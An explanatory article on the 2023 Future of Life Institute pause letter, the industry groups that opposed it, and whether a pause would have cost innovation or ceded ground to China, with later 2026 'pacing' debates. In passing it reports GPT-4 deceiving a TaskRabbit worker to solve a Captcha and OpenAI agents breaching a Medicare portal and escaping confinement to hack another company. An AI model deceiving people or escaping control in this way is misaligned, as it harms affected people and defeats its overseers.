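# How ITIF, Chamber of Progress and other tech groups opposed the 2023 AI pause letter

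## What did the pause letter ask for, and which industry groups opposed it?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from new technology, published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". FLI asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable large language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text and then writes text), two weeks before the letter made the news.

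Technology policy groups in Washington, some with industry funding, objected that a pause would delay useful technology and help China. They included the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), Chamber of Progress and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. At least one prominent reply described a much broader freeze than FLI had proposed.

### The request

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on "all AI labs" to immediately stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Training is the long computation that produces a model. The pause had to be public, include "all key actors", and be verifiable, meaning that outsiders could check whether a lab was keeping to it. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the institute wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". It did not say which governments, or under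 what law.

During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Any system that followed the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", which is the standard of proof in a criminal trial and a very demanding one for software. The OECD's AI principles, which FLI cites in a footnote as a precedent, require only that systems "do not pose unreasonable safety risk".

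FLI also wanted developers to work with policymakers on seven governance measures, as a minimum:

- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarking and similar methods for telling real content from synthetic and for tracing leaked models
- a system of auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
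- public funding for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption

In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), first published on 31 March, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that all of this work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped that a pause would get competing companies to coordinate and help turn public concern into political will.

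FLI wrote in its FAQ that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research and development or for the withdrawal of systems already on the market. OpenAI could have gone on selling GPT-4, and a university could have trained as many smaller models as it liked. FLI expected the pause to bind "a very small pool of actors", the few companies able to build frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time.

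The letter was vaguest about which systems the pause would cover, because FLI gave no test for "more powerful than GPT-4". When the question came up, its staff answered that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power and that a pause could, for example, cover runs above some threshold, but they named no figure. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, thought a pause was a good idea but said in NHPR's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the 'out-of-control' artificial intelligence race* (2023) that the letter was vague and did not take the regulatory problems seriously. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, went further and complained of "no literal proposals", according to Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate*. That is unfair, because the letter lists seven measures, though each takes up only a line or so.

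### Many signatures and no pause

The letter is dated 22 March 2023, but most people first heard of it a week later. Someone shared the embargoed text on social media early, and pranksters added false names before the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had tightened its checks. On 29 March, Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. FLI had 27,565 signatures by 5 May and reported more than 30,000 in September in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). The counter on the letter's page later reached 31,810.

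FLI described the 30,000 signatories as "experts, researchers, industry figures and other leaders". But the page invites any visitor to sign, so the total is better evidence of public support than of expert opinion. The named list is stronger evidence of expert opinion because it includes Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook.

None of the major AI companies heeded the letter, CBS News later reported. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not respond to reporters on the first day. Two days later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declined to commit his company to a pause, saying it would not work without government involvement (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*). Six months after the letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) described the work as "still charging ahead".

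Max Tegmark, the president of FLI, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop companies working towards models beyond GPT-4, and blamed a "race to the bottom" among executives. Musk did not think anyone would agree to the pause either, according to Fortune (2023). Axios judged that the letter had made it normal to voice deep fears about AI in public. The White House secured voluntary safety commitments from tech companies that summer, and the British government called a summit on frontier AI. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, dismissed the voluntary commitments as "not nearly up to the task".

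### The opponents

Both think tanks and trade groups replied to FLI. A think tank employs researchers who publish analysis and recommendations under its name, and it relies on grants and donations, often including corporate ones. Its opposition to a policy is mainly evidence of what its staff believe, and less directly of what its donors want. A trade group promotes the interests of the companies that join or fund it, usually by lobbying, so its opposition is some evidence of what those companies want.

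ITIF is a technology policy think tank. Its Center for Data Innovation responded to the pause letter on 29 March with *The Sky Is Not Falling* (2023), a statement of three short paragraphs. Daniel Castro, then the center's director, wanted the United States and its allies to speed up AI, and thought late deployment was a bigger risk to most people than out-of-control AI.

Chamber of Progress is a Democratic-leaning trade group. Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021) reported that Adam Kovacevich founded it in March 2021, after working for Democrats in Congress and later leading Google's policy and external affairs team. Like Castro, Kovacevich opposed the pause.

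The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which has no connection with Chamber of Progress, calls itself the world's largest business organization on its *About Us* page. Its members range from small firms to global corporations. On 6 April, Michael Richards, then a senior director of policy at its technology center, replied on its behalf that business supported "necessary governance structures" for AI but found the calls for a pause deeply concerning (Richards, 2023).

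On the same day, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, published a reply, *Stop the AI Pause* (2023). According to the copy on the R Street Institute's site, three scholars wrote it: Brent Orrell of AEI, Adam Thierer of R Street and Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution. In it, they disclosed that they had all just served on an AI commission that the U.S. Chamber had assembled. The commission had released a 120-page report the month before.

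These three described the broader freeze, writing in their first sentence that FLI had called for a six-month halt to the "deployment and research" of AI technologies. FLI had not asked for a halt to deployment, and the only research it wanted to stop was the training of models beyond GPT-4. Any estimate of what a pause would have cost depends heavily on which of the two proposals it assumes.

### Money and motives

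ITIF describes itself as an "independent, nonprofit, nonpartisan research and educational institute". In coverage of its reply, Axios called it "industry-funded", and Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, called the Center for Data Innovation "a reliably pro-Big Tech think tank". *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is 'Dangerous'*, a press report that ITIF reposted on its own site, describes the Center as an industry group with backing from Cisco, eBay and Google. These descriptions are compatible with ITIF's own if "independent" means that its staff choose their conclusions, but not if it means free of industry money.

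Chamber of Progress is open about being an industry coalition. The Washington Times (2021) listed Amazon, Facebook, Google, Twitter and Uber among its partners at the launch, and Shaw (2026), in *The Democratic Fundraiser Opening Doors for Big Tech*, names Google, OpenAI and Coinbase among its backers in October 2026. OpenAI's support in 2026 is not evidence that it was funding the group in 2023. In the profile it supplied for the National Law Review's *Chamber of Progress* page, the group states that its corporate partners have no vote on or veto over its positions. That rule stops a company from dictating a particular statement, but the staff know that a company can still leave if it dislikes too many of them.

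The U.S. Chamber speaks for its members and says so. It is less clear how independent its AI commission is from the Chamber. Orrell, Thierer and Meserole call the commission "an independent effort", while Richards calls it the Chamber's own and cites its recommendations to support the Chamber's case.

Google funded both the Center for Data Innovation and Chamber of Progress, and it was one of the few companies the pause would have restricted. The two groups may well have reached their views separately, but their agreement carries less weight than agreement between groups with no common funder.

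The letter's supporters faced a similar charge, mostly because of Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left a few years later. CBS News noted that he was quietly setting up a competing AI company at the time of the letter. *A top venture capitalist says China's ability to take risks* (Prakash, 2023) reported that the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla "80%" suspected that Musk wanted the slowdown "so he could catch up". Khosla also had a stake, since his firm was an early investor in OpenAI. Musk had also given money to FLI, which *Elon Musk and other tech leaders call for pause* (Kelly, 2023) described as a nonprofit he backed. Grimmelmann called it "deeply hypocritical" of Musk to sign after Tesla had fought so hard against accountability for the AI in its cars.

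The terms of the pause fit the suspicion about catching up, because a newcomer with no model as good as GPT-4 could have kept training until it had one while OpenAI paused. But Musk did not write those terms. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, and the other signatories learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign. Some signed against their employers' commercial interest, including research scientists at Google's AI lab DeepMind, whom FLI lists among the prominent signatories, and engineers at Google and Meta.

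Someone with a financial interest in a conclusion can be expected to reach it, so their word alone is weak evidence for it. Their interest is also a reason to ask what they have left out. A think tank supported by Google has little incentive to commission a study showing that a six-month delay would do little harm, so the lack of such a study from ITIF is almost no evidence either way. But a financial interest doesn't make a claim false. Whether a pause would have slowed medical research or let Chinese companies close the gap depends on facts about medicine and those companies, not on who pays Castro's salary. Likewise, even if Musk signed the letter in bad faith, that wouldn't weaken Bengio's reasons for signing.

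The letter also had critics with no industry ties, such as Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who thought it exaggerated what AI could do and so helped the companies sell the technology.

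## Would a six-month pause have held back useful innovation?

A six-month pause would probably have held back some useful innovation, though less than the industry groups suggested. FLI's pause would have delayed products that needed a general model stronger than GPT-4, but not the specialized systems behind many of the benefits the groups described. Neither Castro nor FLI estimated how much innovation a pause would delay.

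### Castro's case

Castro set out his objections in the short statement of 29 March and expanded on them the same week in an interview with James Pethokoukis, a policy writer at the American Enterprise Institute, for the newsletter issue *No to the AI Pause* (2023). He warned that a pause would help China, and argued that nobody had evidence of an existential risk, that safety work could go on alongside development, and that late deployment was the greater danger.

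In ITIF's statement, Castro wrote that the letter's backers had "no evidence" that advanced language models posed an existential risk, meaning a threat of human extinction or of a collapse with no recovery. He also called it "outrageous and unfounded" to compare such models to human cloning and eugenics. The comparison comes from a footnote in which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed technologies that society had already paused, to show that stopping is possible. FLI was not saying that GPT-4 resembled eugenics, but it did describe everything on the list as having "potentially catastrophic effects on society", so Castro had some reason to object to the grouping.

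In the interview, Castro gave a fairer account of the argument he was rejecting, which was that earlier language models had picked up abilities their makers did not predict, such as arithmetic, so later ones might pick up dangerous abilities their makers could not control. He replied that people had also feared gas lighting, railroads and electricity, and that Musk had been wrong about AI almost a decade earlier. He said AI was "neither alive nor magic" and that steady progress in computing was very different from computers becoming self-aware. This doesn't answer the argument, because a program can do something unpredicted and hard to stop without being self-aware, as computer viruses already do.

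Castro's point about safety work is better. He saw no reason it could not proceed alongside development, and researchers do learn things from a new model that they could not have learned from an older one. FLI partly agreed, since it wanted the labs to spend the pause making their existing systems safer and easier to understand. The two sides differed over pace. FLI thought the labs were building models faster than anyone could plan for them, and Castro did not say what should happen if safety work fell behind.

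Castro wrote that if AI came late, people would miss out on better health care, progress on climate change, and fewer workplace and road accidents. In the interview, he added education to the list. He did not say which of these benefits required a model more powerful than GPT-4.

Later in the same interview, Castro said that health care, education and transportation could gain the most from AI but might be the slowest to change, because they are heavily regulated and policymakers fear headlines about accidents. He gave the example of a law that lets only humans write prescriptions, even if an AI system could do it equally well. If he was right, regulation and political caution were the main obstacles to using AI in those sectors in 2023, and a pause in training larger models would have delayed its use there only slightly.

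### Kovacevich, the U.S. Chamber and the fear of a longer pause

Kovacevich made a similar case for AI's benefits in May 2023, after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to the Senate. In Chamber of Progress' *Senate hearing with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman focuses on generative chatbots* (2023), he said lawmakers had some sense of the risks but "less vision for the positive difference AI can make". He pointed to AI that was already helping to save lives and prevent fraud, in fields from public health to finance. He was talking about Congress, not the pause letter. The pause would have left the systems he cited running, since they were already in use.

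The U.S. Chamber wanted the country to lead rather than pause. Richards (2023) argued that the United States should continue research "while building trustworthy AI frameworks". This is Castro's point about parallel work, with examples added. His main example was the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. The framework is voluntary, so a lab could ignore it. FLI had also supported it but still thought a pause was necessary. Richards named no treatment or product that a pause would delay, and most of his reply is about rival countries.

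Some critics worried less about the six months than about what would follow. The computer scientist Andrew Ng said that having governments pause technologies they don't understand "sets a terrible precedent", Axios reported. Pethokoukis, in his essay introducing the Castro interview, feared that the same better-safe-than-sorry reasoning would one day justify a permanent pause. He asked how the pandemic would have gone if someone had paused research on mRNA vaccines in the late 2010s. Hardly anyone at the time knew how much the world would soon need them, and the harm from a delay in AI can be just as hard to foresee.

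The terms set by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave Ng and Pethokoukis grounds for concern. Six months was a minimum, and FLI did not say what would happen if they ended before any lab had met FLI's demanding safety standard. In September 2025, FLI published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Pethokoukis therefore predicted fairly well what FLI would ask for next, although a ban on superintelligence would still allow many models more powerful than GPT-4.

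### FLI's replies

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its FAQ two days after Castro's statement. Neither the FAQ nor *The Pause Letter*, an essay FLI's executive director wrote a year later (Aguirre, 2024), answered Castro or Kovacevich by name. FLI did answer the general charge that a pause would slow progress, replying that the pause concerned only "frontier runs by the largest of AI development efforts" and that nobody would win by building a system that might be uncontrollable.

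That is a good reply to anyone worried about hospital software or safer cars. It doesn't answer concerns about benefits that only stronger general models could bring, because those were the models FLI wanted to pause. In the letter, FLI proposed that society enjoy a long "AI summer" with the systems it already had. Aguirre went further and saw "no reason to believe" that vastly more powerful systems were necessary for advances in health care, science and productivity. That claim is too strong, because general models have since become far better than GPT-4 at programming and mathematics, and it is not obvious that narrower systems could have done the same work.

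FLI's historical example was the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In July 1974, a group of leading biologists had asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments in case they produced dangerous microbes. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California, ruled out some experiments and agreed on safety rules for the rest. FLI wrote that this led to "huge progress in biotechnology". Genentech, founded in 1976, soon used the technique to make human insulin, which American regulators approved in 1982.

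Asilomar shows that a field can stop some of its work for about seven months and still advance quickly afterwards. It doesn't show that the halt caused the progress, and insulin might have arrived a few months sooner without it. The biologists also had an easier task than FLI. They were leaders of their field, most of the scientists concerned worked at universities, and they could name the experiments that worried them. FLI was asking competing companies to stop, without giving them a precise threshold.

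Supporters of a pause also argued that carelessness can hold a technology back for longer than caution does. *Pausing AI is progress*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AI to aviation, where people want "airplanes so safe we don't even have to think about it". Aguirre's example was the 1979 meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which he thought had "effectively shuttered" the American nuclear industry. He overstated this, because utilities had been canceling reactor orders for several years before the accident as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed. Still, a bad enough AI accident could delay useful applications by much more than six months, and Castro left that possibility out of his comparison.

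### Which benefits would have come later?

Breast cancer screening is a good test case, since better health care was the first benefit on Castro's list. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists working with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists working without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance.

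The pause would not have delayed any of this. The AI in the trial is a specialized system for reading mammograms, and training it takes far less computation than training GPT-4. The researchers had finished enrolling women in December 2022, three months before the letter. They needed years of follow-up to see who developed cancer between screenings, and better AI would not have shortened that wait. The broader freeze that Orrell, Thierer and Meserole described could have stopped hospitals from using the system, but FLI had not proposed such a freeze.

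Other benefits depend on stronger general models. A program that can tutor a pupil in any subject, or write and test a large piece of software, gets better mainly when the model underneath it does. The pause would have delayed products like these, but probably by less than six months. Altman told an audience at MIT in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, so for part of the pause OpenAI would have had no GPT-5 training to stop. Labs could also have used the time to collect data, install chips and try out ideas on small models, and then trained faster once the pause ended. Any remaining delay would have affected every product built on the new models.

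The harm from a pause depends heavily on how much of the lost time the labs later make up. Suppose, as a made-up example, that stronger general models will eventually prevent 10,000 deaths a year. If a pause makes everything arrive six months later, 5,000 more people die. If the labs make up four of those months, about 1,700 more die. Even the smaller number is large, so Castro was right to count delay as a harm. But catching up also reduces the extra time a pause gives for safety work.

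### Anthropic's delay in 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was voluntarily delaying pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. The purpose was to improve security and alignment (getting AI systems to act as their makers intend). The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

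The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

A six-week delay in pretraining can set back AI progress by only a few days because most of the work continues. Anthropic's researchers can keep testing ideas on smaller models, so a run that starts in January should use better methods than one that started in November. They also still have their current models to help them. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports a similar result for a different measure, a compulsory wait before a company may use a new model for its own AI research. Using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, it estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait,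 which Anthropic has adopted, by 37. The paper attributes this modest effect to researchers continuing to use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These delays are still much longer than the 2 to 3 days for Anthropic's pretraining delay, probably because the wait applies to each new model, while Anthropic is putting off pretraining only once. All these figures depend on assumptions about how much AI speeds up AI research, and nobody can yet check them against what happens.

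If the estimate is roughly right, Anthropic's delay will do very little harm to innovation, since useful capabilities should also arrive only days late. But it will add very little time for safety. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong, and 2 to 3 days is far less than that. Most of the safety gain would have to come from what Anthropic does with the six weeks, such as fixing a security weakness before it has a more capable model to protect. By the same reasoning, supporters of any short pause can't call it harmless because the labs will quickly catch up and also expect to gain much time from it. Critics who think it would seriously delay useful AI should accept that it would delay dangerous AI too.

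The estimate can't be applied directly to the pause FLI wanted, which covered every lab. If only Anthropic waits, its customers can buy a better model from a competitor that is still training, and a competitor may be the first to develop a dangerous capability. A pause by every lab would prevent both, so customers would lose more, but dangerous capabilities would also be delayed longer. AI also does much more of the research now than it did in 2023, which makes it harder to compare the effects of a delay then and now.

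In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies made the same distinction. They wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing all of them. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) then proposed ways to regulate American labs together. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. If he is right, a six-month pause in 2023 would have done little for safety, even with every lab taking part, unless it led to a longer slowdown. Amodei still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the benefits people would lose, which was also Castro's objection.

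### Was there "no evidence" of existential risk?

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had some evidence that AI was dangerous, but not much about extinction. In its FAQ, FLI cited researchers who had shown that a drug-design model could design biochemical weapons instead. It also cited OpenAI's report that GPT-4 could, with prompting, trick a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a Captcha, a test that keeps programs out of websites. Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told VOA in March 2023 that the gap between GPT-4 and the self-improving superintelligence that people feared seemed "very broad". As he understood OpenAI's documents, GPT-4 could not even learn new facts without retraining.

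Castro was therefore right about GPT-4 itself, if by evidence he meant a demonstration. But FLI wanted to pause the training of more powerful models because of what they might be able to do. Castro dismissed its arguments about those models as "doomsday scenarios" without explaining what was wrong with them.

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most of the cases were from May or June. In June, one agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, though the prime minister called the direct effects minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Another agent escaped confinement and hacked a different AI company. Altman called this the first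 security incident he had felt "very viscerally" and said that OpenAI had stopped training the model, according to Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026). OpenAI thought it had to stop in this case, which also counts against Castro's claim that safety work and development can always go on side by side.

These incidents are good evidence that companies can temporarily lose control of an agent, but much weaker evidence of existential risk. That would require an AI system to keep acting against people's wishes while companies and governments tried to stop it, and to be capable of enormous damage. OpenAI found out about all 19 of its cases and was still able to write them up. The figure of 19 is also not a failure rate, because it includes only the cases the company published and doesn't account for how many tasks its agents completed without trouble.

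In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's review supports Castro's view that catastrophe was not imminent, even for models far stronger than GPT-4. But Castro also wanted more powerful models sooner, and if limited capability is what keeps the risk low, each more powerful model removes some of that protection unless the safeguards also improve.

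## Would a pause have given China an advantage?

Castro's other main objection was that a pause would help China. If American companies had paused for six months while Chinese ones continued at full speed, the United States would probably have lost most, but not all, of the lead it had in 2023. By some measures the lead was shorter in late 2026, so the objection to a pause by the United States alone is stronger now.

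### Who made the argument

In ITIF's statement, Castro mentioned China in a single clause, objecting to "allowing China to gain an advantage" without explaining how a pause would do that. Over the next few weeks, politicians and executives argued that China would not stop, so a pause elsewhere would shorten the American lead. They said a shorter lead would weaken American security and give China more influence over how the world uses AI.

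Mike Rounds, the top Republican on the Senate's AI caucus, opposed the pause on the day the letter made the news. He told Fox News that the United States would be holding itself back unless China was "prepared to show evidence" of doing the same, and he put the disadvantage at "six months to a year". But JD Vance, then a Republican senator and later vice president, was inclined to side with Musk and Wozniak "because these guys know what they're talking about".

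Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said a pause would "simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*). He also thought people might be understating the dangers of AI, and he feared a "race to the bottom" in which companies released systems they did not understand. Max Tegmark of FLI described the same problem in the same words, but concluded that the companies had to stop together. Schmidt wanted them to agree on guardrails among themselves, since few people in government understood the technology, but he did not explain why companies that couldn't resist racing would restrain one another.

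The fullest version of this argument came in April 2023, when three witnesses testified before a Senate Armed Services subcommittee. Fox News reported that Rounds asked them whether America's competitors would pause too. Josh Lospinoso, chief executive of the military technology company Shift5, expected adversaries to continue, leaving the United States "ceding or abdicating leadership on ethics and norms". Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces, feared that Chinese AI would become the world's standard. China had already said that AI models must "display socialist characteristics" and must not help anyone overthrow the state. Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a research organization with large defense contracts, thought it would be "close to impossible" to broker a pause that was "actually verifiable".

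Sankar and Lospinoso both had products to sell to the military. According to Gizmodo, Sankar urged the senators to spend at least 5% of the defense budget on capabilities that would "terrify our adversaries". But parts of their testimony weaken the security argument. Sankar complained that his company found it easier to bring advanced AI to the insurer AIG than to the Army or Air Force, and Lospinoso said American weapons systems were "simply not AI-ready". A military that could not yet use existing models would have lost little, at least at first, by waiting six months for better ones.

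Sankar's fear about standards looks better founded, though the size of the American lead may have little to do with it. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, describes free, downloadable models as central to China's global AI strategy. When the Trump administration reportedly considered acting against those models, American tech companies pushed back, which suggests that some of them rely on the models. Chinese AI gained this foothold while American companies still had the most capable models, so price and openness seem to have mattered more than being ahead.

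### How supporters of the pause replied

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered in its FAQ that six months was "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'". That holds only if the lead was longer than six months, and FLI gave no estimate of the lead. The answer also didn't address part of Rounds's complaint, since a country can lose ground without losing first place. And if FLI had extended the pause until its governance measures were ready, it could no longer have argued that the pause was short.

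FLI also argued that nobody "wins" by building AI that might be uncontrollable. This is a strong reply if the next model might escape control, because a country gains nothing from a system that doesn't obey it. But the models that came soon after GPT-4 were controllable enough to sell, and having them first had some value. The reply also doesn't give the United States a reason to stop alone, because an American pause would not prevent a Chinese company from building the uncontrollable system.

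FLI therefore needed China to take part, and Aguirre told Axios it was "absolutely critical" for China to play a leading role at the British government's AI summit in November 2023. He pointed out that China already made companies get approval before releasing chatbots, and said this proved that governments could slow AI down if they wanted to. That is fair evidence that Beijing would sometimes restrain its own companies. But the approval process controls which products reach the public, while FLI wanted to stop training, and companies can train models in private. China did attend the summit and joined the United States and more than two dozen other countries in a declaration on AI risks, but none of them promised to slow AI down.

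### How much of the lead would a pause use up?

A simple calculation helps here. Suppose the leading country is L months ahead and pauses for P months. Meanwhile the follower advances at a fraction r of the leader's usual pace. When the pause ends:

remaining lead = L − r × P

The table shows the result of a six-month pause, in months. A negative number means the follower has moved ahead. The figures are an illustration, not a forecast.

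| Lead before the pause (L) | Remaining lead if the follower matches the leader's usual pace (r = 1) | Remaining lead if the follower manages half that pace (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 9 |
| 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 |

By this reasoning, Rounds's upper figure of a year is hard to justify. For a six-month pause to set American companies back a year against Chinese ones, Chinese companies would have had to advance twice as fast as American companies normally did, with fewer chips. A slow restart by American companies could have added to the loss, but any time they later made up would have reduced it.

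If the follower is slower than the leader, comparing the lead before and after a pause understates the pause's effect. If a leader is six months ahead of a follower working at half its pace, a six-month pause by the leader cuts the lead to three months. Without the pause, the lead would have grown to nine months, so the leader ends up six months worse off.

If China had stopped all progress too, r would be zero and the lead would not change. Under FLI's terms, however, companies with weaker models could still have trained up to GPT-4's level. Even if every Chinese company had obeyed those terms, the American lead could have shrunk to almost nothing, though China could not have pulled ahead while the pause lasted. The proof of Chinese compliance that Rounds demanded would not have prevented this. FLI would have needed to set a lower limit for companies that were behind, and those companies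 would have had little reason to accept it.

### How long was the lead?

The best estimate of China's lag that covers 2023 comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into a single index of AI capability. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a gap ranging from four to 14 months. The average includes models released up to December 2025, so it is only a rough guide to the gap in March 2023.

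If China had matched the usual American pace during a six-month pause, a seven-month US lead would have shrunk to one month. A 14-month lead would have shrunk to eight, and a four-month lead would have left the United States two months behind. The shortest lead seems unlikely for March 2023. Baidu, one of China's largest tech companies, launched its chatbot Ernie Bot that month, and investors were so disappointed that the company lost $3 billion in market value, as Prakash recounts. Its chief executive, Robin Li, admitted that the product was "not perfect yet" and said he was launching it "because the market demands it". FLI was probably right that six months was too short for China to catch up, but only by a small margin.

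In June 2026, David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead" of China and concluded that "every month counts" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). He was arguing against a strict regulator for AI, like the one for medicines, and did not explain how he arrived at his estimate.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, explained how he measured the gap between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. He took the best open-weight model and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first scored as high on an index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released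 the model's weights on 4 November, and the other 29 are the days that had passed since. The figure will keep rising by one each day until a better open model appears.

Sacks and Raschka could both be right. Sacks spoke six months earlier, before Moonshot narrowed the gap by releasing Kimi K3. He may also have been thinking of models that American companies had not released. Raschka counted only public models, and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

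The measured gap also depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put open models eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions, but only four to six on public ones. Developers can train on material that resembles a public test, sometimes unintentionally, so the secret tests are probably the better guide. The three-month estimate may therefore understate how far behind Moonshot is. But if it is right, and Chinese companies can keep up the American pace unaided, a six-month pause by the United States alone would put them three months ahead.

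### Training on American models' outputs

It is disputed whether Chinese companies can keep up that pace unaided. One way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, White House officials publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, and in September the administration issued a cybersecurity warning about the practice, according to the Center for American Progress.

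Developers everywhere use distillation, and it is not in itself illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. After American companies tightened their defenses against distillation, more than two months passed without a Chinese model that attracted much attention. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026) writes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that some people concluded Chinese progress had depended on copying.

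Moonshot says Kimi K3 improved because of its own changes to the model's architecture. She Zongming sees K3.1 Pro as further evidence of this, since Moonshot improved the model despite the new defenses. Neither argument proves much, because a company can invent a better architecture and still train the model on a rival's answers, and Moonshot could have got past the new defenses or used answers it had already collected.

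The calculation depends heavily on the amount of copying. GPT-4 would have stayed on sale during FLI's pause, so a Chinese company that learned mainly from American models could have kept learning from it. As the company caught up, it would have run out of things to copy and had to make its own discoveries, and r would have fallen. China could then have come close to the United States quite quickly but found it much harder to overtake. For a follower of this kind, the −3 is the result in the table I would trust least.

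Copying also reduces what the United States gains by continuing development, because part of each American advance passes to its rivals. Suppose Chinese companies match the usual American pace while new American models keep appearing, but move at half that pace when the releases stop. A six-month pause would then shorten the American lead by three months instead of six.

### Could anyone check that China had stopped?

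Matheny's doubts about verification were well founded in 2023. FLI had suggested defining the pause by the amount of computation in a training run. Large runs need thousands of specialized chips working for weeks or months, so inspectors could in principle count the chips in big data centers and monitor electricity use. But no country had agreed to such inspections, and negotiating them would almost certainly have taken longer than the pause.

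A longer pause would allow time for inspections, but developers keep finding ways to do more with less computation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4. DeepSeek used about a fifth as many for its R1 model, released in January 2025, and R1 scores 139 on Epoch's index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. A limit set at the size of GPT-4's training run would therefore have allowed R1, a clearly better model. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would give inspectors more data centers to check.

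### From a pause to "pacing"

By 2026, many people inside the AI companies wanted to work on this problem. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of 28 July, had 1,134 signatures when it came out. The signatories wanted Washington to help build tools for slowing AI, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said "they don't want a pause".

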